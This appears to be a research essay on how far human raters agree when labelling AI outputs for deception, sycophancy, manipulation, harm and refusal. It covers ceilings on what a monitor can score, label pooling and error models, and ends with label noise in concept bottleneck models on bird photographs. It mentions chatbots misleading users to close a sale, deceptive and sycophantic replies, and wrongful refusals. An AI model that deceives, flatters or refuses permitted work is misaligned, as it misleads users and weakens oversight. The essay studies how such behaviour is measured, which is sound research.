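Suppose a shop's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that a warranty covers water damage. The chatbot may have learned an outdated policy. It may have the current policy in its instructions and misstate it to close the sale. Or it may be playing a pushy salesman because someone asked it to. The sentence is the same in each case, so a rater who sees only that sentence has to guess which explanation is right.

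A model's written reasoning can help raters judge deception if it includes a plan to mislead. The specialists in *DECOR* also labelled the "thought" that each model wrote before its reply, and their kappa was 0.87, slightly higher than for the replies. But the thought is a self-report that the model was prompted to write, so agreement about its content doesn't establish what the model was doing.

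Some researchers define deception without reference to intent. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) told 22 student raters not to infer intent, and to count a response as deceptive if it left the reader with a misleading impression, even through technically true statements. They also reminded raters that an incorrect response is not necessarily deceptive. These instructions are hard to combine, because an honest mistake also leaves a misleading impression. Raters who can't consider intent have little to distinguish a mistake from deception except signs such as a contradiction between the reasoning and the answer.

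Raters can also disagree about falsehood. In *FFE-Hallu* (2026), two native Persian speakers labelled models' handling of idioms and proverbs as correct, incorrect or hallucinated, and kappa ranged from 0.58 to 0.84 depending on the model. *FFE-Hallu* suggests that stronger models produce more borderline errors, which are harder to judge, but its evidence is mixed. Raw agreement was highest for Qwen3-235B (94%), but the agreement expected by chance was also highest for that model, and its kappa was the lowest.

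### Visible features and inferred ones

The fairest comparisons are between concepts that the same people rated in the same study. Four more papers allow this:

- In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), three authors judged whether a model's answer was sycophantic and, for a smaller set, how its reasoning had drifted.
- *DisaBench* (2026) covers harms to disabled people, in both prompts and responses.
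- In *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (2026), three authors looked for "dark patterns" in 24 outputs from creative work with a model.
- *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) splits sycophancy into three conditions, which three people applied to 48 interactions.

| Source | More visible concept | More inferred concept |
|---|---|---|
| *Talked Out of the Truth* | Sycophantic answer: 0.87 | Type of drift in reasoning: 0.35–0.46 |
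| *DisaBench*, prompts | Type of disability: 0.86 | Harmfulness: 0.63 |
| *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* | Policing the user's tone: 0.63 | Sycophancy: 0.11 |
| Jafari and colleagues | Active listening: 0.30 | Likelihood of harm: 0.16 |
| *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* | Cue from the user: 0.46 | Decline in the quality of the answer's reasoning or accuracy: 0.72 |

The first four rows fit the expected pattern, and so do the responses in *DisaBench*. Raters there agreed most on physical harm and stereotyping, and least on pity (0.09) and erasure (0.18). A rater can point to a dangerous instruction in the text but has to judge pity by how a sentence comes across.

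The last row is an exception, because raters agreed least about a cue in the user's message, which should be easy to see. Raw agreement was also lowest for the cue, so its base rate can't fully explain the result.

When rating sycophancy in *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?*, the authors often noticed agreeable behaviour but disagreed about how much was excessive. They also answered yes most of the time, which lowers kappa, as does a rare label. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) reports 95.57% agreement on whether a chatbot explicitly referred to a relationship with the user, but an alpha of only 0.101. Those figures imply that raters marked the behaviour in about one case in 40.

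Recognising that a model refused is different from judging whether it should have. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), two people labelled 100 replies as full, partial or no compliance and never disagreed. Agreement on whether the refusals were explicit or implied was lower, with a kappa of 0.82. It was lower still in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), where three authors split on 11 of 50 replies, with a kappa of 0.70.

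None of these studies measured agreement on whether a refusal was wrongful. *DelegationBench* comes closest, but its raters chose "refuse" in only 5 to 12 of the 156 scenarios. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.54 on whether the agent should act or hold back, and 0.44 across all four options. Confidence did not indicate agreement. One rater gave the highest confidence score to 155 of 156 answers but agreed with the other two on only 65% and 69% of the scenarios.

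Harm seems harder to judge than refusal, at least for AI judges. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two AI judges labelled replies from Gemini and DeepSeek models. Kappa for refusal was about 0.95 on both sets, but for unsafe compliance it was only 0.47 on Gemini's replies and 0.21 on DeepSeek's. Replacing one judge with the other raised the share of Gemini replies counted as unsafe from 6.4% to 17.4%. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.55 among people judging whether prompts were harmful, but its researchers chose prompts that a strong safety classifier had got wrong.

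Agreement on manipulation spans nearly the whole range from low to high. Earlier figures include alphas above 0.9 for a short list of tactics in farewell messages, and 0.61 for overall scores in the study by Shen and colleagues. In *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), five students looked for manipulation in dialogues and reached a kappa of 0.429. They found shaming and anger fairly easy to label but struggled with feigned innocence, because labelling it requires knowing whether the speaker is really innocent. In *But what is your honest answer?* (2025), raters ranked replies by how manipulative they were, and alpha was only 0.20.

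Raters therefore agree more when they can see a feature in the text, but they also need to know how much of it is enough. The psychiatrists agreed least (ICC 0.087) on whether the chatbot was clear about its limits, even though they could see this on the page.

### Do expertise, training and longer definitions help?

The psychiatrists had detailed descriptions for every score and spent 90 minutes practising and discussing their differences. One of them still gave 92% of replies a 2 out of 5 on chatbot limits. This psychiatrist said in an interview that a high score required the chatbot to remind the user explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. Another thought it was enough for a reply to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

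Jafari and colleagues conclude that such differences reflect clinical philosophies that averaging can't reconcile, though they accept that longer training might have made the scores superficially more consistent. Their conclusion seems right for disagreements about what chatbots should do, but this one would probably shrink if the rubric said whether an explicit reminder was necessary. The psychiatrists could then agree on whether a reply contained one, even if they still disagreed about its importance.

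Some of their other interpretations are less secure. They take the alpha of −0.203 for chatbot limits to mean that one rater's high scores went with another's low ones, but the ICC would then be negative too, and it is slightly positive. The negative alpha more likely reflects a difference in strictness, since the most lenient psychiatrist averaged 3.8 on this factor and the strictest 2.1. The paper also describes 5 as the best score on every factor but later treats high scores on the harm factors as meaning more harm, so it is unclear whether the strictest psychiatrist thought the replies dangerous or safe.

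Clinicians have agreed much better on a related task. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) reports agreement of about 0.77 among clinicians who rated simulated conversations as best practice, suboptimal or potentially very harmful. According to *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes the rubric, the developers narrowed the questions and arranged them in a flow. This may have improved agreement, but the clinicians also had fewer options and saw whole conversations, so the two studies can't show how much the rubric contributed.

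Raters who work out definitions together can reach very high agreement. For *Code Red!* (2025), three authors discussed the labels, extended the definitions and selected examples before grading the harmfulness of 1,000 replies to programming requests. Alpha was 0.95, but it was measured only among the people who had worked out the definitions.

The HealthBench data suggest that better information would help doctors agree more than extra expertise would. They disagreed on 28.0% of cases when the prompt lacked context or was ambiguously worded, 13.4% when the medicine itself was uncertain, and 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. Matching doctors to questions in their specialty made no detectable difference, but this was a weak test because Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess each doctor's specialty from the cases that doctor had rated.

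Doctors disagreed slightly more about criteria that required a value judgement than about factual ones. The paper attributes 81.8% of the variation in labels to individual cases. That share includes real differences in quality between answers, which doctors often agree about, so the paper overstates the problem by treating the whole share as noise in their judgements.

### When papers report only a model's agreement with people

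Many papers report how well an AI judge agrees with human labels but not how well the humans agreed with one another, and the two can differ considerably. In *The Granularity Gap*, kappa was 0.78 between the AI judge and the combined human verdict, but 0.58 between individual people. On the severity scale, which is the paper's main subject, it was only 0.21, partly because ordinary kappa treats close scores as complete disagreement. The judge also missed three of the nine replies that people considered sycophantic.

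*LH-Deception* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.732 between its AI auditor and labels from three human experts, but this doesn't show whether the experts agreed with each other. Asad and colleagues report that their monitor matched human labels of deception with an F1 score of 0.916 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect), which also doesn't show whether people agreed with each other. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports 75.2% agreement between people, but that figure can't be corrected for chance without knowing how often they said yes.

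In *DarkBench* (2025), Kran, Nguyen and colleagues had three people label 1,680 examples for six manipulative patterns. Their agreement table compares these people with three AI annotators, but not with each other. For harmful content, kappa was between 0.90 and 0.98. For sycophancy, it was 0.73 with GPT-4o and 0.27 with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Without knowing how well the people agreed with each other, a developer who gets 0.27 can't tell how much of the disagreement a better annotator model would remove.

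## Calculating the limit that disagreement sets

The kappa between two raters sets a limit, but the limit is higher than the kappa itself and applies to something narrower than a model's accuracy. Many researchers would treat the kappa itself as the limit, so that if two raters agree at 0.44, no model could score above 0.44 against either of them. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), for example, reports that people labelling scientific questions agreed at a kappa of only 0.17, and concludes that this figure "caps everything".

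### A perfect detector and an imperfect rater

The two raters whose kappa was 0.44 each called 10% of replies manipulative. Suppose there is a fact about which replies are manipulative, and that 100 in every 1,000 are. Each rater independently catches 70% of these and wrongly flags 3.3% (one in 30) of the 900 harmless replies. So each rater flags 70 manipulative replies and 30 harmless ones. Both raters flag 49 of the same manipulative replies (70% of 70) and one of the same harmless replies. That is 50 replies, or 5% of the total, which gives the kappa of 0.44.

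A perfect detector would flag exactly the 100 manipulative replies. It would agree with one of the raters on 70 flagged replies and 870 passed ones, or 94% of all replies. Chance agreement is 82%, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.67.

The detector scores above the supposed limit of 0.44 because only the rater makes mistakes when a rater is compared with the detector. When two raters disagree, either may be wrong. A developer who stops work when a model reaches 0.44 has a model about as accurate as one more rater, provided its errors are unrelated to the raters'.

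### The square root of reliability

It is no coincidence that 0.67 is the square root of 0.44. Let s be the share of manipulative replies that a rater catches and f the share of harmless ones that the rater wrongly flags. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, then:

covariance of the truth with one rating = (s − f) × variance of the truth

covariance of two ratings = (s − f)² × variance of the truth

The second line requires independent errors: once we know whether a reply is manipulative, one rater's answer tells us nothing more about the other's. Dividing each covariance by the relevant standard deviations turns it into a correlation, and gives:

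correlation of two ratings = (correlation of the truth with one rating)²

For two raters who say yes equally often, kappa equals the correlation between their labels. The correlation between one rater's labels and the truth is therefore the square root of the reliability. *Classical Measurement Errors* derives the same result for scores on any scale. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2025) states that reliability was originally defined as the square of a rater's correlation with the truth, and that kappa is very close to this value for yes-or-no ratings of more than about 20 cases.

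The psychologist Charles Spearman used the same reasoning to correct correlations for unreliable measurement. His attenuation formula is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

A monitor that always gives the same reply the same score has a reliability of 1. If it correlates at 0.50 with a rater whose reliability is 0.44, its estimated correlation with the truth is 0.50 divided by the square root of 0.44, or about 0.75. This estimate is too high if the monitor has learned the rater's mistakes, because those shared mistakes raise the observed correlation.

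A version of the square-root result holds even if no truth lies behind the labels. Let p be the probability that a rater drawn at random from the pool would say yes to a particular reply. A model that sees only the reply can't know which rater will judge it, so it can do no better than predict p. Its correlation with the rater's label is at most:

√(variance of p / variance of the labels)

The ratio inside the root is the correlation between two randomly drawn raters, which is again the reliability. When a correlation is positive, kappa can't exceed it, so the same limit applies to kappa. Vanbelle and colleagues also note that the "true" value behind a yes-or-no rating is best understood as a probability.

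A model can exceed this limit if it learns one rater's habits and is then tested on that rater's labels. In *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman cite a classifier that agreed much better with the rater whose labels it learned from than with another rater. The limit for such a model depends on how consistent that first rater is.

### Pooling several ratings

Averaging several ratings of the same reply reduces the noise in them. If one rating has reliability r, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k ratings:

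k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

| Ratings averaged | Reliability | Highest correlation a model can reach with the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The formula works the same way for questionnaires. *Standard Formulation* calculates that doubling a 12-item test whose items correlate at 0.2 raises its reliability from 0.75 to 0.86.

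Many projects take a majority vote instead of an average. In the invented case, all three raters catch a manipulative reply 34.3% of the time, and exactly two catch it 44.1% of the time. The majority vote therefore catches 78% of manipulative replies, compared with 70% for one rater. It wrongly flags only 0.3% of harmless replies, because two raters rarely make the same false alarm by chance.

A majority vote isn't always the best rule for a rare concept. A majority of five such raters would catch 84% of manipulative replies. If the company instead flagged every reply that at least two of the five called manipulative, it would catch 97% and wrongly flag about 1% of the other replies. These raters miss manipulative replies far more often than they raise false alarms, so two yes answers are good evidence even when the other three raters say no.

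Pooling also makes models look better in evaluations, since a model scores higher against a cleaner set of labels. In *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), an AI system's ratings of scientific figures fell within one point of the average human rating 93.4% of the time, while two people's ratings fell within one point of each other 71.5% of the time. The paper warns that these are different quantities and that the first doesn't show superhuman performance. *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (2026) describes human annotations as a clear upper bound, but their pooled agreement is 1.0 "by construction", so it isn't evidence of what a model could reach.

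In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and an AI judge scored 168 images. Pairs of people agreed at an average quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.531. The judge's kappa was 0.729 against the majority, higher than for any pair of people, but only 0.532 to 0.581 against individuals.

Quadratic-weighted kappa behaves much like a correlation, so dividing the judge's average score against individuals (0.556) by the square root of 0.531 gives an estimated correlation of 0.76 with the opinion of the whole pool. The paper also reports that the judge correlated at 0.698 with the average of the four people. That average has a reliability of 0.82 by the Spearman-Brown formula, and correcting for this gives 0.77. One person's estimated correlation with the pool's opinion is 0.73. The judge was therefore slightly better than a typical person at predicting that opinion, with room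 to improve. This is a more modest result than the comparison of 0.729 with 0.531 suggests.

### Models that beat their raters

A model can learn from inconsistent people and still be more consistent than they are. Richie and colleagues tested this by simulating two raters whose chance of saying yes rose with a single number, x. Each rater said yes 50% of the time at x = 0 and 73% of the time at x = 1. Each rater labelled half of the 1,000 training cases, and both labelled the same 100 test cases. The researchers trained a simple model on the combined training labels and repeated the whole procedure 100 times.

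The raters agreed with each other at an average kappa of 0.16, and the model agreed with them at about 0.35. The model had used hundreds of cases to learn where yes becomes more likely than no, and it always gave the likelier answer, while the raters answered partly at random. Its score is below 0.40, the square root of 0.16, and is about the highest that yes-or-no answers can reach in this set-up, because they don't distinguish a near-certain yes from one that is only slightly more likely than no.

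In a second experiment, the researchers varied how consistent the raters were, how much their standards differed, and how much information the model lacked. They sometimes made the model's answers partly random too. The model beat the raters' agreement in 46 of 54 combinations. In the other eight, the raters used information that the model lacked, and in seven of those the model's answers were also partly random. The eighth combined very consistent raters, identical standards and the largest amount of missing information.

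When one rater was stricter than the other, the model's lead grew because it learned a cut-off between theirs, and so agreed with each rater more than they agreed with each other. The model also had the higher agreement in the combination the researchers considered realistic, where the raters had a kappa of 0.61 and slightly different standards, and a little information was missing. A monitor that sees only the latest reply, while the raters read the whole conversation, would be more like the cases in which the model agreed with the raters less than they agreed with each other.

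Boguslav and Cohen found 20 real systems, in six papers, that scored above the agreement between raters. Their median score was 0.836, while the median agreement between raters was 0.75. One of the papers concerned deception in real trials, where raters' kappa was between 0.01 and 0.20.

These examples are weaker evidence than the simulations because most compare a system's F1 score with raters' kappa, and the two are equivalent only when chance agreement is close to zero. On an even mix of honest and deceptive testimony, a coin toss would get an F1 of about 0.5, which exceeds a kappa of 0.20. Boguslav and Cohen were also looking for systems that did better than raters, and the median score among all the systems they analysed was 0.14 below the agreement between raters. Richie and colleagues used the same measure for the model and the raters, so their result does refute the claim that a model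 can't exceed the raters' agreement.

### Bounding accuracy when nobody knows the truth

An overseer usually wants to know how often a model is right, and not only how often it agrees with people. The upper limit on raters' accuracy in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, mentioned earlier, is:

accuracy of the average rater ≤ √(average agreement between raters)

This holds if raters tend to be right about the same cases, or if each is right independently of the others. In the invented case, the raters agree on 90% of replies, so their average accuracy can't exceed 94.9%, and it is actually 94%.

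The paper then derives a lower limit on the model's accuracy, which is the model's agreement with the pooled labels. This limit holds if, where the pooled label is wrong, the model gives the right answer at least as often as any particular wrong one. If the model's lower limit is above the raters' upper limit, the model is more accurate than the average rater.

The researchers checked these conditions on two sets of 100 images, and both held. Ten people judged the most common colour in each image of one set, and ten judged the most common shape in each image of the other. The researchers then applied the method to a dataset in which people say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The estimated limit for the average rater was 87.9%, and the model SemBERT matched the pooled labels 91.9% of the time. On sentiment ratings with five categories, the best model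 matched 59.1% of the pooled labels, below the raters' limit of 66.0%, so the method couldn't show whether the model or the average rater was more accurate.

The condition on the model is doubtful when the model was trained on the same kind of labels it is tested on. Where raters share a mistake, the model may have learned it too, and the method then counts each repeated mistake as a correct answer. The paper recommends collecting a small set of true labels to check for this. Accuracy, like raw agreement, can be high for a rare concept even if a monitor never flags anything.

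### When raters make the same mistakes

Suppose every rater misses the same 30 of the 100 manipulative replies and makes no other mistakes. They all flag the same 70 replies, so kappa is 1, but their detection rate is only 70%. Collecting more ratings would not reveal the other 30. A perfect detector would flag those 30 as well, so it would get a kappa of only 0.81 against these raters. A model that missed the same 30 would get 1, so a developer who compared the two by this score would choose the worse one.

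Real errors are more likely to overlap in part, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose half of the manipulative replies are blatant and every rater catches them, while the other half are subtle and each rater independently catches 40%. The overall detection rate is again 70%, and the false-alarm rate is 3.3% as before. The table compares this case with the other two:

| Raters' mistakes | Kappa between raters | One rater catches | Majority of three catches | Perfect detector's kappa with one rater | Square root of raters' kappa |
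|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.44 | 70% | 78% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Concentrated on subtle replies | 0.54 | 70% | 68% | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Identical, with no false alarms | 1.00 | 70% | 70% | 0.81 | 1.00 |

When the mistakes fall mostly on subtle replies, the raters agree more, but a majority vote catches fewer manipulative replies than one rater does. The perfect detector also scores below the square-root limit of 0.74. A model could reach that limit only by giving subtle replies lower scores to reflect how many raters would miss them. The square root of kappa therefore limits how well a model can predict the raters' judgments, and it matches a perfect detector's score only if the raters' errors are independent.

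The psychiatric cases described earlier, in which doctors' answers fell into a few large groups, suggest that people's errors do overlap. AI judges have the same problem. For *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), researchers compared nine judges' answers with reference labels. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in the whole dataset. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

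9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives a likely reason, which is that AI judges share training data, model families and training methods. High agreement between them can therefore be hard to interpret. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, two leading models from different companies agreed at a kappa of 0.60, more than three times the figure for people. The models may have applied the definitions more consistently than people did, or they may have had the same biases, and the agreement score doesn't show which.

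Keeping only the cases on which raters agree still leaves noise in the labels. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman model a dataset as a mixture of easy cases, on which everyone agrees, and hard cases, which raters label at random. If two raters agree on 900 of 1,000 cases and use both labels equally often, kappa is 0.80. Under this model, about 800 cases are easy and the raters agree by chance on the other 100, so about 11% of the agreed labels are noise. Allowing for sampling error, the share could be as high as 13.8%. More raters would expose most of these chance agreements, but not a mistake that everyone makes.

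### Estimating each rater's errors

A majority vote gives a careful rater and a careless one the same weight. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each rater's error rates without knowing the true answers, using patient records as their example. The method is now standard for combining labels, and *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* applies it to anaesthetists rating patients' health and dentists examining teeth.

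For a yes-or-no concept, the method works as follows:

1. Start with a rough probability that each reply is manipulative, such as the share of raters who said yes.
2. Treat those probabilities as correct, and calculate the base rate and how often each rater catches manipulative replies and wrongly flags harmless ones.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability for each reply, giving more weight to more accurate raters.
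4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

The third step uses Bayes' rule. Suppose two of the raters from the invented case say yes to a reply and a third says no. Manipulative replies that get this pattern make up 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 1.47% of all replies. Harmless replies that get it make up 0.9 × 0.033 × 0.033 × 0.967, or about 0.1%. The probability that the reply is manipulative is therefore about 94%. If only one of the three says yes, it is 18%.

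Finding raters' error rates without an answer key requires at least three raters. Two raters' answers form a table with four cells that add up to 100%, which gives only three independent numbers for five unknowns: a base rate, two detection rates and two false-alarm rates. Three raters produce eight possible patterns of answers, which give seven independent numbers for seven unknowns. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) solves the three-rater case exactly, using how often pairs and trios of results coincide.

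The kappa of 0.44 shows what the third rater adds. At least three different situations produce exactly the same table for two raters, even with independent errors and equally good raters:

| Base rate | Manipulative replies each rater catches | Harmless replies each rater flags | Two raters both say yes (per 1,000) | Three raters all say yes (per 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7% | 100% | 5.6% | 50 | 47 |
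| 10% | 70% | 3.3% | 50 | 34 |
| 20% | 50% | 0% | 50 | 25 |

With two raters, a company can't tell whether the raters catch every manipulative reply or only half. Adding a third independent rater would let the company work this out, given enough replies. The raters' answers still don't show which group of replies is the manipulative one, so the company has to assume that raters are more likely to say yes to a manipulative reply than to a harmless one.

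The rest of the calculation depends on raters making errors independently. If all raters miss the same 30 replies, they agree completely, and the method estimates that every rater is perfect and that the base rate is 7%. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) explains that without independence, researchers can't use the Dawid-Skene method and can at best calculate a range of possible values. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with three AI judges, two of which share training data and prompts. A calculation that assumes independence counts those two judges' agreement as two separate pieces of evidence and produces the wrong label.

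The method can also attribute errors to the wrong rater. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated 500 patients who each took four similar blood tests and one bacterial culture. In one scenario, the blood tests tended to miss the same infected patients. When the culture detected an infection that the blood tests had missed, an analysis that assumed the tests' errors were independent tended to treat the culture's result as a false positive. The analysis therefore underestimated how often the culture was negative for uninfected patients, and its 95% interval contained the true value in only 8.3% of the simulated datasets. The method could similarly overestimate the error rate of a careful reviewer who notices manipulation that four colleagues overlook.

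Assuming that the culture was always right produced even worse estimates, so the Dawid-Skene method can still be better than trusting one senior reviewer. Researchers can also add dependence between errors to the model, but they have to guess its form. Keddie and colleagues did this when they reanalysed the test results of 320 patients in Thailand, and their estimate of the share of infections that the culture caught ranged from 60% to 74%, depending on which errors they allowed to be related.

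The ratings may not show which guess is right. van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues found in *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research* that standard checks of a model's fit have trouble detecting related errors. Rare concepts add another difficulty. In simulations from *Latent Class Analysis*, a study of tests for a parasitic disease, low base rates made estimates of prevalence and detection rates very unreliable in small samples without true labels.

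In *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (2004), Albert and Dodd examined how estimates from latent class models depend on assumptions about related errors. According to a National Institutes of Health summary of their work, it is nearly impossible to tell the competing assumptions apart, but having true labels for even a small percentage of cases makes the estimates insensitive to which assumption is chosen.

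A company looking for mistakes that all its raters share should spend part of its budget on replies that every rater passed. If all raters miss the same 30 manipulative replies in 1,000, those 30 are among the 930 replies that every rater judged not manipulative. Thoroughly investigating 200 of the 930, using the operator's hidden instructions and other evidence that raters didn't have, would find about six manipulative replies on average. Investigating only disputed replies would find none, because the raters agreed on every reply.

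### Labels with no fact behind them

Only one of the three ceilings distinguished at the start, the ceiling on measured agreement, can be calculated from kappa. It equals the square root of the raters' kappa. Disagreement doesn't limit how accurate a model can be about the truth, although it can prevent anyone from demonstrating that accuracy. What an overseer can learn or correct depends on whether the overseer and the raters mean the same thing by a concept, which the raters' kappa doesn't measure.

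The ceiling on accuracy makes sense only if there is a right answer. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman argue that a patient presumably has a disease or doesn't, however hard it is to diagnose, but current theory may not determine the correct label for a hard sentence. They recommend leaving such cases out of tests until the theory improves. Leaving them out would make a test of a manipulation monitor cleaner, but it would also remove the borderline replies a company most needs guidance on.

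Other researchers doubt that every item has a single correct label. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* cites Aroyo and Welty's criticism of the "single-truth myth", and Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's finding that some disagreement about whether one sentence follows from another is intrinsic to the task. SemBERT appeared to beat the average rater on this task. If some of the sentence pairs have no single correct label, the comparison has no clear meaning for those pairs.

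A researcher can still calculate how well a model could at best predict people's answers. If three-quarters of raters would call a companion app's tearful goodbye message harmless, a model that predicts "harmless" will match a randomly chosen rater 75% of the time, and no model that sees only the message can do better on it. Averaging the share of raters who give the most common answer across all messages gives the highest rate at which such a model can agree with a single rater.

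With few ratings per message, the calculated limit is too high. Suppose raters are evenly split on a message, so the true limit is 50%. Any three of them will split at least two to one, and the majority's share will average 75%. A project with three ratings per message could therefore greatly overestimate how predictable its concept is. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* corrects for a related bias in its own measure of disagreement.

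When no fact determines the correct label, a monitor can still predict the share of raters who would say yes, and a developer can test that prediction against new ratings. If a manager sets the standard, raters can be right or wrong about it, and the company can measure their errors by having the manager label a sample of replies, including some that every rater approved.

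## Following label errors through a concept bottleneck model

A concept bottleneck model bases each decision on several predicted concepts, so small error rates add up. If a decision uses ten concepts, each predicted correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, all ten are correct in about 60% of cases (0.95 to the tenth power). The share would be 95% if the errors always fell on the same cases, and 50% if no two errors ever fell on the same case.

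A wrong concept doesn't always produce a wrong decision, because the model weighs it against the others. Park and colleagues trained a model that predicted 112 concepts in photographs of birds with an average accuracy of 96.5%. If its errors were independent, it would get all 112 right in about 2% of photographs, yet it named the correct species in 74.3% of them. Multiplying the concept accuracies therefore can't predict how much label errors will harm a decision. Researchers have to measure the harm, and they have mostly done so on this one set of bird photographs.

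### How the bird labels hide disagreement

The dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species, each labelled for 312 attributes. A single crowdworker, not a bird expert, supplied each label, so we can't tell from the dataset how often two people would agree about the same photograph. However, Koh and colleagues noticed that some workers called a species' belly red while others called it rufous, a reddish brown.

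To solve this, they took the majority vote for each species, as described earlier, and then dropped every attribute that fewer than ten species had, which left 112. The votes come from photographs of different birds, rather than from several ratings of one case. Males and females of a species can have different plumage, and a bird may have its back to the camera. After the vote, every photograph of a species has the same 112 labels, with no sign that the workers disagreed. Later researchers kept the procedure. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) uses it because the original labels are too noisy, but warns that it can make a model less fair in some cases.

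Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the species labels with the workers' original labels. Only 82% matched, and 84% of those the worker was fully certain about. In nearly two-thirds of the mismatches, the worker had marked a feature as present that the species label marks as absent. The workers made mistakes too. One described the body and tail of a bird whose photograph shows only its head.

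When concept labels are assigned by species, a model can score 100% on the concepts by recognising the species and outputting its labels, without detecting any of the concepts in the image. High concept accuracy on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to detect a curved beak.

For the knee x-rays, radiologists assessed eight of the ten concepts only in patients who had at some point reached at least grade 2 for osteoarthritis in one knee. Koh and colleagues followed earlier work and entered zero for everyone else. A zero for bone spurs can therefore mean either that a radiologist saw none or that nobody looked because the patient's grades were low. In the second case, the concept label comes from the grade it is supposed to explain.

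### Flipping labels at random

Park and colleagues flipped each yes-or-no concept label in the training data with a fixed probability. They trained the concept predictor g and the decision function f separately, and then measured how well the model named birds:

| Labels flipped | Species named correctly | Concepts predicted correctly | Species named correctly once every concept is corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
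| 0% | 74.3% | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 57.7% | 93.8% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 50.3% | 91.6% | 95.7% |
| 30% | 23.3% | 89.1% | 89.4% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 85.4% | 53.1% |

Flipping 10% of the concept labels lowered accuracy by 16.6 points. Flipping 40% made the model almost useless, although its concept accuracy fell by only 11 points. Changing species labels instead did much less harm.

Concept accuracy understates the damage because many concepts are rare. Suppose a concept is present in 500 of 5,000 photographs. Flipping 10% of the labels removes 50 correct positive labels and adds 450 wrong ones, so half the positive labels are now wrong. If 40% are flipped, only 300 of the 2,100 positive labels are correct. A model that always answered "absent" would still be right about this concept in 90% of the photographs.

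About 23% of the concepts lost more accuracy than average, and Park and colleagues call these susceptible. With 40% of labels flipped, the model's accuracy was 39.6% on susceptible concepts and 98.6% on the rest. Some concepts will always do worse than average, so the 23% means little by itself. It matters more that for 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the most influence on the model's decision were all susceptible. Park and colleagues suggest that susceptible concepts are more ambiguous. They also mention rarity, which seems the more likely reason, since they flipped every label with the same probability.

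Correcting the concepts can't undo all of this, because f learned from the flipped labels too. For Le Conte's sparrow, f normally gives a lot of weight to features such as white upperparts and a grey back. After training with 40% of labels flipped, it gave the grey back very little weight, so correcting that concept no longer helped much.

The 99.8% in the first row is also less impressive than it looks, because a full set of species labels identifies the species, so correcting all 112 concepts reveals the answer. When Saralajew and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier on the crowdworkers' original labels for each photograph, the best named only 37.5% of species correctly. The workers' mistakes and the features hidden from view both lower this figure, but it is a better guide than the 99.8% to what a real reviewer's corrections could achieve.

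Random flips did less harm on a second dataset, Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), which has 37,322 images of 50 kinds of animal. Flipping 30% of the labels lowered accuracy by 9.4 points on AwA2, compared with 51 points on the bird dataset, CUB. AwA2 has about 750 images per animal, while CUB has about 60 per species, so random errors probably cancel out better in AwA2. But flipping 40% of the AwA2 labels lowered accuracy from 86.5% to 41.9%.

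Concept accuracy also poorly predicts the quality of decisions across the two datasets. With clean labels, the AwA2 model got 78.5% of concepts right and correctly identified 86.5% of the animals, while the worst bird model got more concepts right (85.4%) but correctly identified only 4.0% of the species.

### What random flips leave out

Real raters don't disagree at random. Their answers can cluster, and they can make the same mistakes. With enough data, a model can average out random errors, but it will learn a consistent error as if it were part of the concept.

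Park and colleagues also tried flipping labels within groups such as wing colours, and flipping neighbouring concepts together. The results were broadly similar, though concept accuracy fell slightly more at high noise levels. But none of these tests represents a group of raters who share a different definition.

In another experiment that comes closer, they asked ChatGPT which of the 112 attributes each species has, and its answers matched the human labels only 21.8% of the time. That figure probably counts only attributes marked as present, because two sets of mostly negative labels would otherwise match far more often. A model trained on ChatGPT's labels still named 68.5% of the birds correctly, only 5.8 points below the model trained on human labels. Randomly flipping just 10% of the labels lowered accuracy nearly three times as much.

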